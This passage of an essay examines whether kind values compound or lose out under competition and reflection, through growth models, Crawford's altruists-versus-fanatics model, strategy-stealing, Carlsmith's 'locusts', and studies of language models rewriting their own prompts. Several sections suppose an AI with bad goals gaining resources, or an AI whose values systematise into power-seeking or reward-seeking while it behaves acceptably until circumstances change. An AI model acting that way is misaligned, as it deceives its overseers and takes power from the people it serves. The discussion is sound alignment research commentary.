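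Suppose a cell grows by 25% in a good period and shrinks by 15% in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. The average change is +5%, but a cell that has one of each ends up at 1.25 × 0.85 = 1.0625 times its original size, or only about 3.1% growth per period. Now suppose two cells pool what they have after every period and divide it equally. Half the time, one has a good period and the other has a bad one, so both grow by 5%. In four typical periods, the pair has two good results once, two bad results once, and one of each twice. Each cell ends up at 1.25 × 1.05 × 1.05 × 0.85 ≈ 1.171 times its original size, or about 4% growth per period.

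The general formula comes from logarithms, which turn repeated multiplication into addition. Let x be the proportional change in a short period, with average μ and standard deviation σ, a measure of how much luck varies. For small changes,

ln(1 + x) ≈ x − x²/2

The average of x is μ, and the average of x² is close to σ², so someone who grows alone has a long-run growth rate of

μ − σ²/2

When N members pool and share equally, each gets the average of N separate changes. If their luck is independent, this average still has mean μ, but its variance falls from σ² to σ²/N. The long-run growth rate becomes

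μ − σ²/(2N)

With μ = 0.05 and σ = 0.2, the results are:

| Members who share | Long-run growth per period | Typical size after 100 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 20 times the start |
| 2 | 4% | 55 times |
| 5 | 4.6% | 99 times |
| 10 | 4.8% | 122 times |
| No limit | 5% | 148 times |

The first partner brings half of the possible gain. A typical pair's lead over a typical loner compounds at about 1% per period.

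But loners also average about 148 times their starting size after 100 periods, because a few of them are extraordinarily lucky. About 16% of loners do better than this average, and most do much worse. A group's influence depends on its total, which includes its luckiest members. Among 1,000 loners, the luckiest few keep the total growing at nearly 5% per period for very roughly the first 350 periods. Until then, the typical sharer is ahead of the typical loner, but sharers as a group have gained little or no influence.

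The lucky member of a pair also has a reason to leave. If one cell has just grown to 1.25 and the other has shrunk to 0.85, pooling leaves each with 1.05, so the lucky cell would have 19% more by keeping everything. If it then grew alone at 3% per period instead of 4%, it would typically take about 17 periods to fall behind where sharing would have left it. Peters and Adamou avoid this problem by imagining a mutation that forces cells to share, for instance through a common membrane. They show that pairs that share will outgrow single cells over time. But people can walk away, so human sharing also needs something that holds the group together.

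### Who gains from pooling

The model assumes that sharing uses up no resources. With the numbers above, even an unlimited group gains at most 2 percentage points of growth per period, so sharing slows growth if collecting and distributing resources uses up more than that. Pooling also helps less when members have good and bad periods at the same time. If luck has a correlation of 0.5 between members, a pair grows at 3.5% and no group can exceed 4%. Farmers in one valley who all suffer the same drought can do little for one another and would gain more by sharing with farmers in other valleys. To that extent, cooperation in the model is more useful between people whose circumstances differ.

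The model does not favour cooperation with people who are always worse off. Someone with an average gain of 5% benefits from pairing with a partner whose average is above 3%, assuming their luck varies equally. If the partner's average is only 2%, the pair grows at 2.5%, and the stronger member would do better alone. A person who cares for a disabled neighbour might have to accept slower growth. *Evolution of cooperation in networked heterogeneous fluctuating environments* (2019) extends the model to networks and similarly finds that, when members differ, the result depends on their traits and on who shares with whom.

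The model also assumes that resources never run out. Peters and Adamou compare this to a water lily that keeps doubling until it covers the pond. *Cooperation dynamics in the networked geometric Brownian motion* (2019) suggests that the model could apply to countries that join unions for stable growth, but warns that it fits poorly where space or resources are limited. Once all the space is taken, a group can keep growing only by taking space from another.

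Sharing can also be beneficial without exponential growth. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) gives an example with two pairs of foragers, one that shares food and one that does not. In each pair, one forager finds plenty and the other finds nothing. The lucky sharer feeds her partner, who returns the favour when their luck reverses. The lucky non-sharer lets her partner starve, so nobody is left to help her when her luck runs out. Extra food is worth less to someone who already has a lot, so a forager with plenty loses little by sharing and can save a life.

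Vallstrom predicts that people will cooperate more as they become richer and safer, because giving will require less sacrifice. If sharing also makes groups richer, wealth and sharing would increase each other, and the willingness to share could compound. He cites experiments in which people who could divide money however they liked gave away a smaller fraction of larger sums, and others in which people were more willing to lie when the incentive was greater. In another study, wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people. These results fit his prediction but are only indirect evidence for it, because richer people differ from poorer people in many ways and none of these studies followed people as they became richer.

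A loop of this kind would also work for a gang. Peters and Adamou describe the cooperation in their model as driven by self-interest, not altruism, and the formula doesn't include how members treat outsiders. For example, farmers might have μ = 0.05 and σ = 0.2, while raiders, who gain more on average but run greater risks, might have μ = 0.08 and σ = 0.4.

| Group | Growth alone | Growth in a group of four |
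|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 3% | 4.5% |
| Raiders | 0% | 6% |

A lone raider does not grow, but four raiders who share their loot outgrow four farmers. Pooling brings the raiders four times as much extra growth as it brings the farmers, because the raiders' luck varies twice as much. The raiders may also slow the farmers' growth by stealing from them.

Pooling encourages kindness between groups only if they gain more by sharing with each other than by robbing each other. When two groups of four farmers merge, growth rises only from 4.5% to 4.75% per period, even if their luck is completely independent. A group would do better to raid if raiding added more than a quarter of a percentage point to its growth.

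## The case that other drives accumulate as well or better

If Christiano's argument about patience is right, altruists have an advantage over people who ignore the distant future, but not over fanatics who plan for it just as carefully. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, modelled what could happen when all three groups compete. He uses "fanatics" to mean people who care strongly about the future but have terrible plans for it, such as Nazis or violent religious extremists.

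### Altruists, fanatics and everyone else

Crawford uses the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary game theory and describes how groups gain and lose ground in a population:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is group i's share of the population, and fᵢ is the rate at which its values spread, through children or converts. The average rate, f̄, weights each group by its share. A group's share grows as long as its values spread faster than average. Because f̄ rises as the fastest groups grow, a group's share can start to shrink even if its own rate stays the same.

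With only altruists and short-sighted people, the altruists' odds grow by a factor of e^(st) over a time t, where s is the difference between the two rates. Suppose altruists start at 1% and s is 0.1. To reach 5%, their odds have to rise from 1/99 to 1/19, a factor of about 5.2, which takes

t = ln(5.2) / 0.1 ≈ 16.5

units of time. (Crawford's text gives 7, but by his equation the altruists would have only about 2% by then.) They reach half the population after 46 units. A unit could be a year or a decade, depending on how fast values spread, so the model shows where the shares are heading but not how soon they get there.

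Crawford then adds fanatics, who start at 0.2% with a rate of 1.8. Altruists start at 1% with a rate of 1.5, and everyone else has a rate of 1.

| Time | Altruists | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 9.0% | 81.0% |
| 8.4 | 20.1% | 50.0% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 17.6% | 70.7% | 11.7% |
| 15 | 5.2% | 94.5% | 0.3% |

At time 5, altruists have grown tenfold and still outnumber the fanatics, but the fanatics overtake them at about 5.4. The altruists' share peaks at about 20% near time 8.4, when fanatics already make up half the population. Altruists keep gaining on the short-sighted majority throughout, even after their own share starts to fall.

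Crawford finds it implausible that one fanatical group would always spread faster than altruists, and no more plausible that altruists would always spread faster than every fanatical group. In an appendix, he gives altruists 5% of the population and divides the rest equally among ten fanatical groups. The fanatical groups take turns growing at a rate of 2, while the other nine grow at 0.8. Altruists always grow at 1.5, so some fanatical group is always growing faster than they are, but each fanatical group averages only 0.92 over a full cycle. If each turn lasts one unit of time, altruists make up about 95% of the population after all ten groups have had a turn.

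The result therefore depends on how long fanatical movements keep their momentum. Crawford points out that they recruit well among people who are frightened or want to belong, citing Nazism, Maoism and the Christianity of the Crusades and the Inquisitions. Nazism lost power after twelve years, and China's leaders abandoned much of Maoism soon after Mao died, which looks more like movements taking turns in power than like one growing steadily. The Inquisitions, however, lasted for centuries. The model also leaves out that a movement may need only one period in power if it uses that time to kill its rivals or make its rule permanent.

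Influence depends on more than numbers, and Crawford sees reasons why either altruists or fanatics could have more influence per person. Altruists may reason better and find allies more easily, while fanatics are readier to seize power and silence critics. He also expects altruists to hesitate before drastic action, because they know they could be wrong about both the consequences and their own values, and they care how much damage a mistake would do. People with no long-term aims may hesitate less and still change the distant future. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

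This is a gap in Christiano's argument, which assumes that influence over the future goes to those who most want it. But an altruist who waits avoids some irreversible mistakes as well as losing some influence, and the model includes only the lost influence.

### Copying a rival's plan

Crawford's fanatics win because he has them grow at a higher rate, and a defender of Christiano could ask why altruists wouldn't copy whatever makes them grow faster. The assumption that they could is called the strategy-stealing assumption, after a mathematical argument about games such as noughts and crosses. The second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy too.

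In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano imagines that an AI with bad goals controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. He borrows an argument from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, which treats the humans as 99 groups with 1% each. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each should end up with as much as the AI, so humans should keep 99%.

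By the same symmetry, altruists who started with 1% would still have 1%. Strategy-stealing therefore supports the persistence of good values, but it gives no reason to expect them to grow.

Taylor's argument assumes a fixed total, so whatever one group gains, the others lose. Suppose instead that one group can wreck a city that it doesn't care about but everyone else loves. That group can demand payment for leaving the city alone. The others can't copy this strategy, because wrecking the city would hurt only them.

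Some goals may also be easier to pursue on a large scale. It is much easier for an owner to check whether a manager or an AI has raised profits than whether customers' lives have improved. Groups may find it easier to unite around a simple goal than a complicated one. In the discussion of his post, Christiano said he was particularly worried that people would hand their resources to an AI with bad goals because it seemed like a good idea at the time. People who did this would not benefit from good strategies they could have used themselves.

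### Losses that everyone wants to avoid

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the strategy-stealing assumption in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He distinguishes cases where the assumption fails from cases where competition leaves everybody worse off, and thinks people often confuse the two.

Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), written a year before his hopeful fable about cooperation, gives an example of competition that hurts everyone. A thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so without filters nobody makes any money. If every farm runs a filter, which costs $300 a month, each earns $700.

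But any owner who switches off her filter saves $300 a month and loses only $1 from her own waste, so she gains $299 whatever the others do. If all but one do this, the one who keeps his filter on loses $299 a month while the others each make $1, and he will probably be the first to go out of business. Alexander thinks many kinds of competition work like this. People who sacrifice something they value to get ahead replace those who refuse, until everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody is ahead.

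Conscientious owners do badly here, but all the owners want the same thing. A rule that made everyone use a filter would raise each farm's profit from nothing to $700. Carlsmith gives arms races as another example, since both sides would rather spend less on weapons. His solution is coordination, which he admits is hard, but he hopes better technology will help people make promises that others can trust. Alexander is more worried, because he thinks spare resources and physical limits have so far held such races back and that technology will weaken both.

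### Rivals that want only to expand

Coordination to avoid waste works only if both sides dislike the waste. Carlsmith's hardest case is what he calls a locust, an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. He contrasts it with an AI that wants to make paperclips, which could agree with an altruist not to waste galaxies because both want to use them later. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, so it would have no reason to sign such an agreement.

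An altruist can't copy this strategy either, because nothing would be left to do good with. How much the locust gains from its extra speed depends on whether others can defend what they have settled. If a locust fleet and an altruist fleet race towards the same galaxies and the locusts are 1% faster, they reach every galaxy first and the altruists lose nearly everything. If the fleets set off in opposite directions and can defend what they reach, the locusts travel 1% further and cover only about 3% more space (1.01³ ≈ 1.03), so the altruists lose very little.

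One reader of the talk put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80%. The reader argued that places in space are so far apart, and take so long to reach, that whoever arrives first can probably defend them with a small part of their resources unless an attacker uses far more. If almost nothing is lost when defence has the advantage and almost everything is lost when it does not, doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the value of the future on average.

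The estimate helps show what the disagreement is about, but it is a guess. Carlsmith was struck by how confidently people tell him that defence will win in space. The reader also said that defence could take more resources if the most efficient structures are easy targets, or if attackers can set off destructive chain reactions. The figure also leaves out vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space itself that would destroy everything it reached. The reader thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that triggering it is physically possible. If it is, one careless or hostile group with few resources could destroy what everyone else had built.

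It is also unclear where locusts would come from. At the talk, an audience member noted that moral limits or a dislike of destruction could hold back agents with bad values too. Carlsmith conceded that he had been free to choose the rival that would give good values the most trouble. When someone else said there are no locusts yet, he argued that competition pushes agents toward becoming them. A firm might pursue growth to make its owners rich and keep pursuing it long after they have any use for more money. If such firms grow faster than firms whose owners stop to enjoy their wealth, they will hold a growing share of the economy, even if nobody intended this.

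Carlsmith adds that a world of locusts might contain some of what people value. Agents that build spaceships and fight intelligent rivals have to be intelligent, and if any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, they will be conscious too. They might also cooperate with useful partners. But he sees little reason for them to be kind to the weak, who have nothing to offer. Competition may therefore preserve cooperation while removing compassion, so anyone who claims that prosocial drives accumulate has to specify whether they mean cooperation or compassion.

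### What scruples cost

Carlsmith lists several reasons why good values can be a handicap even against more ordinary rivals. A good agent may refuse to lie, cheat or steal. It may stop to think while a reckless rival acts, or have to protect frail humans whom its rival ignores. The winning strategy might also involve tyranny or suffering, and then a good agent could copy it only by doing the harm it wants to prevent.

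The size of these handicaps depends on whether their cost grows with an agent's wealth. Suppose two groups each start with 100 units of wealth and earn 5% a period, but one also spends 1 unit a period caring for people who can give nothing in return.

| Periods | Caring group's share if care always costs 1 unit | Share if care costs 1% of its wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 44% | 28% |
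| 300 | 44% | 5% |

If caring has a fixed cost, the caring group falls slightly behind early on and then keeps pace, because the cost soon becomes a tiny share of its wealth. If the cost grows with its wealth, the group keeps falling further behind. Feeding and protecting the people alive today is probably close to a fixed cost. Refusing to cheat is more like a growing one, since it could mean giving up some gain in every deal. But people prefer to trade with those who do not cheat them, so honesty may make up for these losses as long as others can recognise it.

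Concern about suffering could use up resources in the same way. A group that wants both to create happiness and to prevent suffering has to check every new space settlement for harm, while a group that wants to fill space with happy beings and doesn't mind if some suffer along the way can skip the checks. Some writers call this the "upside-focused colonist curse" and expect the winners of a race to settle space to care little about suffering.

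The second group could instead follow the strategy-stealing approach of expanding first and dealing with suffering later. This works for choices that can wait, such as what kinds of happy beings to create, but not for suffering that the expansion causes or wars with others the group meets on the way. A group that spends centuries ignoring suffering may also no longer care about it when the time comes to act. Christiano's answer is that machines could preserve values reliably, so his argument depends on that technology existing before the race gets far.

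### What competition has rewarded so far

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had described a similar danger in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a future in which people can copy their minds into computers. Minds that work all the time might make more copies of themselves than minds that spend time on play, art and friendship, and eventually replace them. Minds might also replace parts of themselves with purchased programs that do the same job better, until the economy ran efficiently but nobody in it was conscious.

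Bostrom considered the objection that these activities must have been useful because people evolved to enjoy them. He thought some might have evolved as displays, since someone with the energy to dance or joke well is probably healthy and clever. If future minds can prove their abilities with less effort, the displays will no longer give them an advantage. This is a coherent account of what could happen, but it depends on free competition between minds that can copy themselves, which nobody has observed.

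The economist Robin Hanson argues from history that evolution favoured skill at what people call "evil" more strongly than skill at what they call "good". Early human groups, he says, developed norms against violence, bragging and forming secret alliances, which let them live in larger groups. But the people who did best were those who appeared to follow the norms while plotting with their allies, and selection for this skill made people cleverer. In his account, war did most to shape culture in the farming era, and religions came to support it. Capitalism, which many people consider close to evil, has had that role in the industrial era.

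One reader asked why there are so few psychopaths if evil characteristics help people succeed. This is a fair objection to the idea that selection favours cruelty, but it is weaker against Hanson's argument, in which the winners are good at making friends and looking honest. A bigger problem is that he defines evil so broadly. Soldiers who win a war usually cooperate closely and make great sacrifices for one another. Trade mostly benefits both sides, even when the traders are selfish. His examples support the claim that competition drives change better than they support the claim that motives to injure or dominate people grow faster than motives to help them.

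Hanson's account of the recent past also complicates his thesis, because it implies that norms have held back the stronger forces for over a century. He thinks national governments have increasingly limited capitalism since about 1900, and that since the Second World War activists have reshaped culture and limited both governments and capitalism. He attributes this to wealth and peace, which he thinks have weakened selection on culture and let it drift in directions that cannot last.

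Hanson expects either capitalism to bring culture back under control or groups with many children, such as the Amish, to replace today's societies. It would be hard to call the second outcome a victory for evil, because the Amish refuse to fight in wars and are known for helping their neighbours rebuild burnt barns. But much of their help stays within their own community, so universal concern would not have won either.

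### Where the two sides disagree

Most of these writers think unrestrained competition is dangerous, but they disagree about whether anyone should restrain it. Bostrom suggested a "singleton", a single authority powerful enough to control how humanity evolves. Alexander hoped for a superintelligent AI with human values that would do much the same. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require some limits, at least on the creation of locusts. The idea also frightens him, because people who set out to build a wise authority may end up with a tyranny or a world in which nothing new can grow.

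Hanson thinks today's shared values are changing too fast to be worth protecting with a world government, and that limiting competition would only let them drift further. He still wants some norms, and hopes the ones that survive will prevent the worst harms of competition. He and Carlsmith disagree partly about whether it would be easier to correct too much competition, which might make a society lose its compassion, or too much control, which might leave it unable to notice that its rulers were wrong.

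Whether good values need such protection depends partly on how much of morality can be postponed. Generosity can be, as Christiano's argument assumes, so it puts an altruist at little disadvantage during the race. But someone who thinks it is wrong to deceive or exploit people along the way has to act on that belief throughout. She might still do well if honesty wins her enough allies, or if groups can hold what they have against faster rivals.

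Christiano and Hanson also disagree about how well the past predicts the future. Hanson expects the forces that shaped foragers, farmers and firms to keep shaping what comes next. Christiano thinks machine intelligence could remove the obstacles that have held patient altruists back. Historical evidence therefore bears more directly on Hanson's claim than on Christiano's. But machines that can preserve values would preserve a fanatic's as faithfully as an altruist's. Even if Christiano is right about the technology, he still needs a reason to expect altruists to use it first or most.

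## What reflection does to a mixture of motives

Altruists might gain most from machines that preserve people's values if reflection tends to make people more altruistic. Nearly everyone starts with a mixture of motives. The same woman may want to help strangers, get rich and see her rivals fail. Before she could use such a machine, she would have to decide which values to keep.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes a method for such decisions that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1971. You start with moral judgements you made in good conditions for thinking, then look for general principles that would explain and extend them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, you revise one of them until they fit. The method doesn't specify which to revise, and much of the disagreement about reflection is over that choice.

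### Bargaining and pruning

Shard theorists expect reflection to produce something like a bargain between motives. Consider a man with one learned influence that makes him generous to friends and another that makes him careful with money at work. Each is active only in certain situations, so a single moral rule can fit both if it leads to generosity with friends and care with money at work. Neither influence bears on other cases, such as giving to strangers abroad. On this account, people test moral theories against their intuitions because a theory has to fit several influences at once, and any influence strong enough to matter retains some effect on which theory they accept.

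Some shard theorists find this hopeful for AI. Even if training produced mostly alien motives, a few humane ones could secure a small part of a vast future, which would still be a lot. When a reader asked what would stop the alien motives from eliminating the humane ones, a shard theorist answered that only the humane motives' own influence would, but added that people have many competing values and rarely end up with only one.

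People have never been able to delete a motive at will, but an AI might be able to. Another reader guessed that, with that ability, they would keep a few ambitions, such as doing good, gaining money or power, and mastering a skill. They would delete their other motives, including vengefulness and the desire for good food.

A motive that never affects a decision is especially easy to delete. One example from these debates is a psychopath who loves money and power and would get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. The thrill would never be worth the consequences, so he might as well train himself out of the urge. Removing weak motives in this way is a form of compounding, but it favours whichever motives are already strongest. A ruthless man with a faint dislike of hurting people could remove the dislike for the same reason.

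### Fewer and simpler values

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks bargaining could leave some motives with almost no power. His *Value systematization* (2023) describes a process in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of simpler, broader ones, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. The agent has to balance simplicity against conservatism, his term for keeping the values it already has.

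Utilitarians are his clearest example. They start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare. Someone who once valued honesty for its own sake might then decide it matters only for its results, and start lying whenever that seems useful. Less extreme cases include people who extend their concern for those around them to a much wider circle, and people whose childhood love of winning games becomes a desire for large-scale achievement.

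For AI, the result depends on which values the agent groups together:

- Human morality and cooperation with other AIs might become benevolence towards all agents.
- Curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might become a desire for power over the world.
- Obedience and appearing trustworthy might become a desire for high reward.

Ngo expects such an AI to behave acceptably at first, because serious misbehaviour would conflict with many of its values. That might change only when it faces a new situation. He compares this to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning the election.

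Values can also become narrower. Someone who wants to do good in general may gradually come to care mostly about one cause. If all but one of an agent's values fit under a single principle, the remaining value makes the set much more complicated, so the agent may drop it. Kindness could be the principle the agent keeps or the value it drops.

One reader objected that an agent has no reason to make this change. If you love Alice and Bob, you may find that the best way to help them is to improve the whole economy, but that doesn't mean you have to start loving everyone. Ngo replied that when people's values conflict, they often give no clear answer. For instance, many people would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but would refuse to push a man into its path to save the five. They may also believe that it makes no moral difference whether they use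 a lever or their hands. Someone who holds all three views has to give up at least one to be consistent.

Another reader replied that people could add exceptions. Expert chess players' rules become more detailed and full of exceptions as they improve, and moral judgement might develop the same way. Adding exceptions seems at least as natural as simplifying, especially for people who never write their principles down.

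Putting a value into words may change it. In *People Can Start Investigating AI Value Reflection and Systematization*, a call for experiments on language models, one reader gives the example of someone who feels bad when people and some animals suffer. This person sums up the feeling as "I don't like it when other beings feel bad". After repeating that often enough, they may start to feel bad when shrimp suffer, which never bothered them before. A simple summary can also spread hostility, for example if a man who dislikes three foreign neighbours tells himself that he dislikes foreigners.

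There is limited evidence that people simplify their values. People seldom try to systematise their taste in food, and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt found that even in the West, educated people are the most inclined to justify all their moral judgements in terms of harm. The habit may therefore come partly from schooling. One critic suspects that many self-described utilitarians have simplified only what they say and still have other motives. Ngo himself thinks AIs may systematise their values much less than people do.

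### How wealth divides a mixed agent's resources

An agent could keep all its motives and still devote almost everything to one of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, is therefore not much reassured by Amodei's point that language models inherit many motives from human text. He argues that a superintelligence that wants a hundred things is as dangerous as one that wants a single thing. One reader who agreed reasoned that if an agent's goals have diminishing returns at different rates, the agent will eventually put nearly all its resources into the goal whose returns diminish most slowly.

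A small example shows how this works. An agent divides R units of resources between two goals, giving x to one and y to the other, so as to maximise

√x + ln y

Both goals have diminishing returns, but ln y flattens out faster. The total is highest when a little more x adds as much as a little more y, so 1/(2√x) = 1/y, which means y = 2√x. Substituting this into x + y = R gives √x = √(R + 1) − 1.

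| Total resources | Given to x | Given to y | Share for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 100 | 82 | 18 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 9,802 | 198 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 998,002 | 1,998 | 0.2% |

The agent's values are the same in every row. Somebody who watched it spend 3 units would think y was its main goal and be badly wrong about what it would do with a million. This is a good reason to be cautious about judging an AI or a person by how they behave when they have little power.

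But y can grow even as its share falls. Between the third and fourth rows, it rises from 18 units to 198. If y is the welfare of people alive today, 198 units may be plenty, as long as the agent's use of the other 9,802 doesn't hurt them.

The result also depends on the utility curves. An agent that maximises √x + √y splits its resources equally at every level of wealth, and one that maximises 3√x + √y always gives y a tenth of them. If x has no diminishing returns, so that the agent maximises x + ln y, y gets exactly one unit whenever the agent has more than one, and its share shrinks as the agent gets richer.

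Finally, the example assumes that the agent maximises one fixed sum without constraints. A rule against taking people's land, for example, would limit what the agent could do for x. Bargaining would also change the division. John Nash's standard formula maximises the product of what each side gains from a deal. If x would get nothing without a deal and y would get one unit, both √x and ln y start at zero, and the formula maximises √x × ln y. y then gets about 36% of 100 units and 21% of 10,000, compared with 18% and 2% in the table. An AI with mixed motives would therefore be considerably safer if shard theorists are right about bargaining, unless one motive became able to delete the others.

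None of this determines whether kindness is x or y. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith considers the hope that selfish desires can be fully satisfied. A rich woman can use only so many houses, but there may always be someone else to help. Kindness would then be x, and its share would grow with wealth. He considers this a convenient assumption that needs evidence. He also asks why, if people's selfish desires can be satisfied, nobody could build an AI whose desires can be satisfied too. A desire to dominate may never be satisfied either, since there may always be someone else to rule.

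### Whether another mind would keep its kindness

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that kindness would survive reflection in a mind very different from ours. He thinks human kindness evolved because kind people had more children, presumably because they formed alliances more easily. Other traits could have served the same purpose, such as a reputation for honesty or a mind that others can easily read. Human kindness also involves many details, such as how long patience lasts and how people guard against fakers, and an AI might get these wrong in ways nobody thought to check.

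Soares suggests that people feel others' pain partly because the brain uses the same machinery to understand other people as to understand itself. An AI built differently might never develop that response from the same training. Even if it became somewhat kind, it might lose that kindness when it tried to make its motives consistent. For instance, it might notice that it is kind to people in front of its camera but not to people far away. A person who would save a drowning child nearby but not a distant one may resolve the same conflict by caring more about distant children. The AI could instead drop kindness altogether, which would be just as consistent.

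Reflection doesn't always favour the strongest motive. Soares describes a person who loves mocking political opponents but feels a slight doubt about it, and eventually stops because of that doubt. The pleasure is much stronger, but the doubt affects how the person judges it. This is a problem for the pruning argument, which predicts that the stronger motive survives. Whether a person approves of a motive may matter more than how strong it is.

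One supporter of shard theory used a similar idea to argue that kindness can survive reflection. An agent that already cares about others, and approves of caring, will avoid revisions that it expects to remove its concern. Kindness would then be most at risk before the agent had come to approve of it. The supporter agreed that getting an AI to that point would probably be hard.

Soares concedes that his specific examples are implausible, but uses them to argue that small differences in how a mind reflects can lead to large differences in what it ends up wanting. One reader replied that the whole argument depends on how sensitive reflection is to such differences, and asked for direct arguments about that. The examples show that kindness could disappear, but not how likely that is.

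### Whether people would agree

Carlsmith asks why the same argument would not apply to people. People also have conflicting motives, and how they settle those conflicts also depends on small details. One answer is that people are similar enough to reach much the same values if they reflect for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a "convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

Agreement between moral systems in ordinary cases is weak evidence that they agree in extreme ones. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, think in similar ways and read the same blogs. But with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it to be empty. Scott Alexander compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city and then split.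 The shared track represents ordinary cases, where nearly all moral systems approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor.

Yudkowsky thinks a future spent repeating one perfect experience forever would be worthless, while some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with it. Enough reflection might change one side's mind, but nobody has shown that it would.

These disagreements are mostly between people who care about others, so they are evidence against convergence but not evidence that reflection leads to cruelty. Carlsmith thinks a great many people, given complete power, would do far better than an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips. He worries more about anyone having that much power. He points out that people have never shared exactly the same values, and that they live together partly because laws, incentives and other people's strength limit what each can do.

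### People who would keep their cruelty

David Althaus, who studies the risk of vast future suffering, worries about two kinds of people whose values might stay harmful however long they reflected. The first have malevolent traits such as sadism or psychopathy. Some of them dislike these urges and would remove them if they could, but others approve of them and see empathy as a weakness. If approving of their own kindness protects it in kind people, approval would protect cruelty in these sadists in the same way.

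The second are fanatics, whose ideologies forbid questioning and treat doubters as evil. In a pilot survey Althaus reports, 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish sinners. The question was hypothetical, and people might answer differently if they really could build a hell. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that only a handful of people would want others to suffer forever.

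Althaus worries less about ordinary selfishness. Most people care a little about animals, but not enough to give up meat, and he hopes better technology will make kindness so easy that even weak concern is enough to change what they do. Another writer replied that new technology also produced factory farming, which made meat cheaper but morally worse. Althaus agreed that there is no strong reason to expect technology to make people more moral. But he thinks altruists could often pay selfish people to cause less suffering, which would be much harder with people who want the suffering for its own sake.

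Refusing to reflect can preserve any value, including a good one. A pacifist who won't listen to arguments for war will probably remain a pacifist. Althaus's argument therefore shows how cruelty could persist, but it doesn't show that reflection would make cruelty grow. The argument is most troubling when combined with Crawford's point about hesitant altruists, since fanatics may gain influence while kind people are still examining their values.

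### Language models that revise their own instructions

Researchers can repeatedly observe something like reflection in language models. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools for rewriting their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each model began with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared itself finished. In some of the 54 runs, the model had no assigned goal. In others, its task was to make itself happier or better, and it had to work out what that meant.

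Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and persisted through repeated revision, including one run with more than 100 changes. This is not evidence that the values compounded. Stroganov found that the words expressing them changed over time but did not accumulate.

The models differed much more in when they stopped. Both Claude models declared that they had finished in every run. Claude Opus 4.5 usually did so after one to three rounds, explaining that further changes without evidence of a problem would be "dishonest". GPT-4o declared that it had finished in only 11% of its runs. In the rest, it kept adding material, such as frameworks for calming people in a crisis. In Ngo's terms, Claude's behaviour looks like conservatism, and GPT-4o's additions are the opposite of simplification.

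The experiment can't show that kind motives prevail over cruel ones, because the models began as trained assistants, with no known mixture of kind and harmful motives. It also measured what the prompts said, not the models' behavior. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) found that models' actions often fail to match their stated values, even when the models reason explicitly first. A more informative experiment would give a model both helpful and harmful tendencies, let it revise itself, and then test how it behaved.

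Current models may also lack settled values to reflect on. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) asked models to judge closely related cases from the same ethical standpoint and found that they contradicted their own earlier judgements. MINT Lab looked for circular preferences by asking models to choose between many pairs of options. If a model prefers A to B, and A+ has more of whatever makes A valuable, the model should also prefer A+ to B, but models sometimes didn't. An influential earlier experiment had found surprisingly coherent values emerging in larger models, but MINT Lab concludes that models are still some way from having coherent values. A model that contradicts itself might appear to have changed its values after reflection when it would have given a different answer anyway.

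*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) followed language models as they played characters with assigned values in repeated conversations with one another. Few characters changed much after their first two conversations. By the stricter of two measures, 1.9% of GPT-4o's characters drifted, compared with 6.4% for Gemma-4-E4B, the least stable model. But many characters assigned balanced values ended up closer to traditional values and to valuing security over self-expression. Because later drift was rare, most of this shift probably happened as soon as the models began to play the characters. The study tested conversation rather than reflection, but its results suggest that a model may lose a balance of values before it can examine them.

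## Whether kind and harmful habits strengthen themselves within a life

People usually act without examining their motives as deliberately as accounts of reflection suppose. For an adult's kindness to grow as the toy-sharing child's did, helping has to feel good, the good feeling has to lead to more helping, and the habit has to carry over to situations where nobody has rewarded it yet. Harmful habits have to meet the same conditions to grow.

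### Whether helping feels good

In 2008, Dunn, Aknin and Norton gave 46 people money to spend either on themselves or on someone else, and those who spent it on others were happier afterwards. Kim, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Prosocial spending encourages happiness*, repeated the experiment with 133 people. Using the original analysis, they found no significant difference, but people who spent on others scored higher on a more direct measure of happiness.

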